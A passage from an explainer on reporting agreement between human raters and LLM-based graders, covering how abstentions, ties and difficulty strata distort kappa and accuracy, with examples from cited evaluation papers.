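| State how ties and abstentions are handled, and how common they are | Shows how many cases dropped out |
| Check whether abstentions are related to difficulty | Addresses difficulty directly |

The other practices mostly concern naming the scale and choosing a suitable statistic. None involves reporting agreement separately by difficulty stratum or including a trivial baseline, so a paper could follow all eleven without revealing that its grader only recognises refusals.

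For a rubric with several criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting agreement at three levels: pooled over all decisions, averaged over criteria, and for the final verdict on each item. Averaging over criteria keeps a common, easy criterion from dominating the result, but it doesn't help if a single criterion mixes refusals with contested responses.

Stratifying by difficulty makes it more likely that a rater gives every item in a stratum the same label. In the worked example, the human labeled all 100 refusals safe, so κ is 0 despite 99% agreement, and the correlations are undefined. The useful result for that stratum is the number of false alarms, which is one in 100.

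Agreement can change considerably depending on how abstentions are counted. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 cases in which the human and the judge can each answer "cannot assess". Excluding those answers gives an accuracy of 71%, counting them as negative verdicts gives 70%, and treating them as a third label gives 60%.

Excluding abstentions can also remove the hard cases. Suppose the grader in the worked example abstains on half of the contested responses. It would have agreed with the human on 50% of those, and it agrees on 90% of the contested responses it does grade. Excluding the abstentions raises its agreement on contested responses from 70% to 90% and its overall agreement from 96.1% to 98.5%. The grader still gives a verdict on 95% of all responses but on only 50% of the contested ones, so evaluators should report coverage for each stratum.

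Tied scores also need a stated rule, especially if the evaluator tunes it. To calculate pairwise accuracy, translation researchers choose a threshold for each metric and count smaller score differences as ties. Perrella and colleagues found that choosing this threshold on the test data favours metrics with continuous scores. When they removed all human ties from the data, GEMBA-MQM ranked second to last, but a copy with tiny random changes to its scores ranked second. Choosing the threshold on a separate data set didn't fully solve the problem, because the result then depended on whether that set had a similar share of ties to the test data.

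Two recent papers report some of the detail the checklist leaves out. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports how many responses of each type its jailbreak classifiers flag, and separates false positives from false negatives. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that find software flaws, publishes all four cells of the confusion matrix for six sets of 100 judgments, and information on the cases where its three human labellers disagreed.

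Readers can recalculate the results from the published cells. *CheckerBench* reports a pooled κ of 0.85, while κ in the six sets ranges from 0.76 to 0.86 and averages 0.82. The pooled figure is higher than the average because the share of positive labels differs between the sets. A separate confusion matrix for items with split votes would show how often the judge agrees with the majority on those items.
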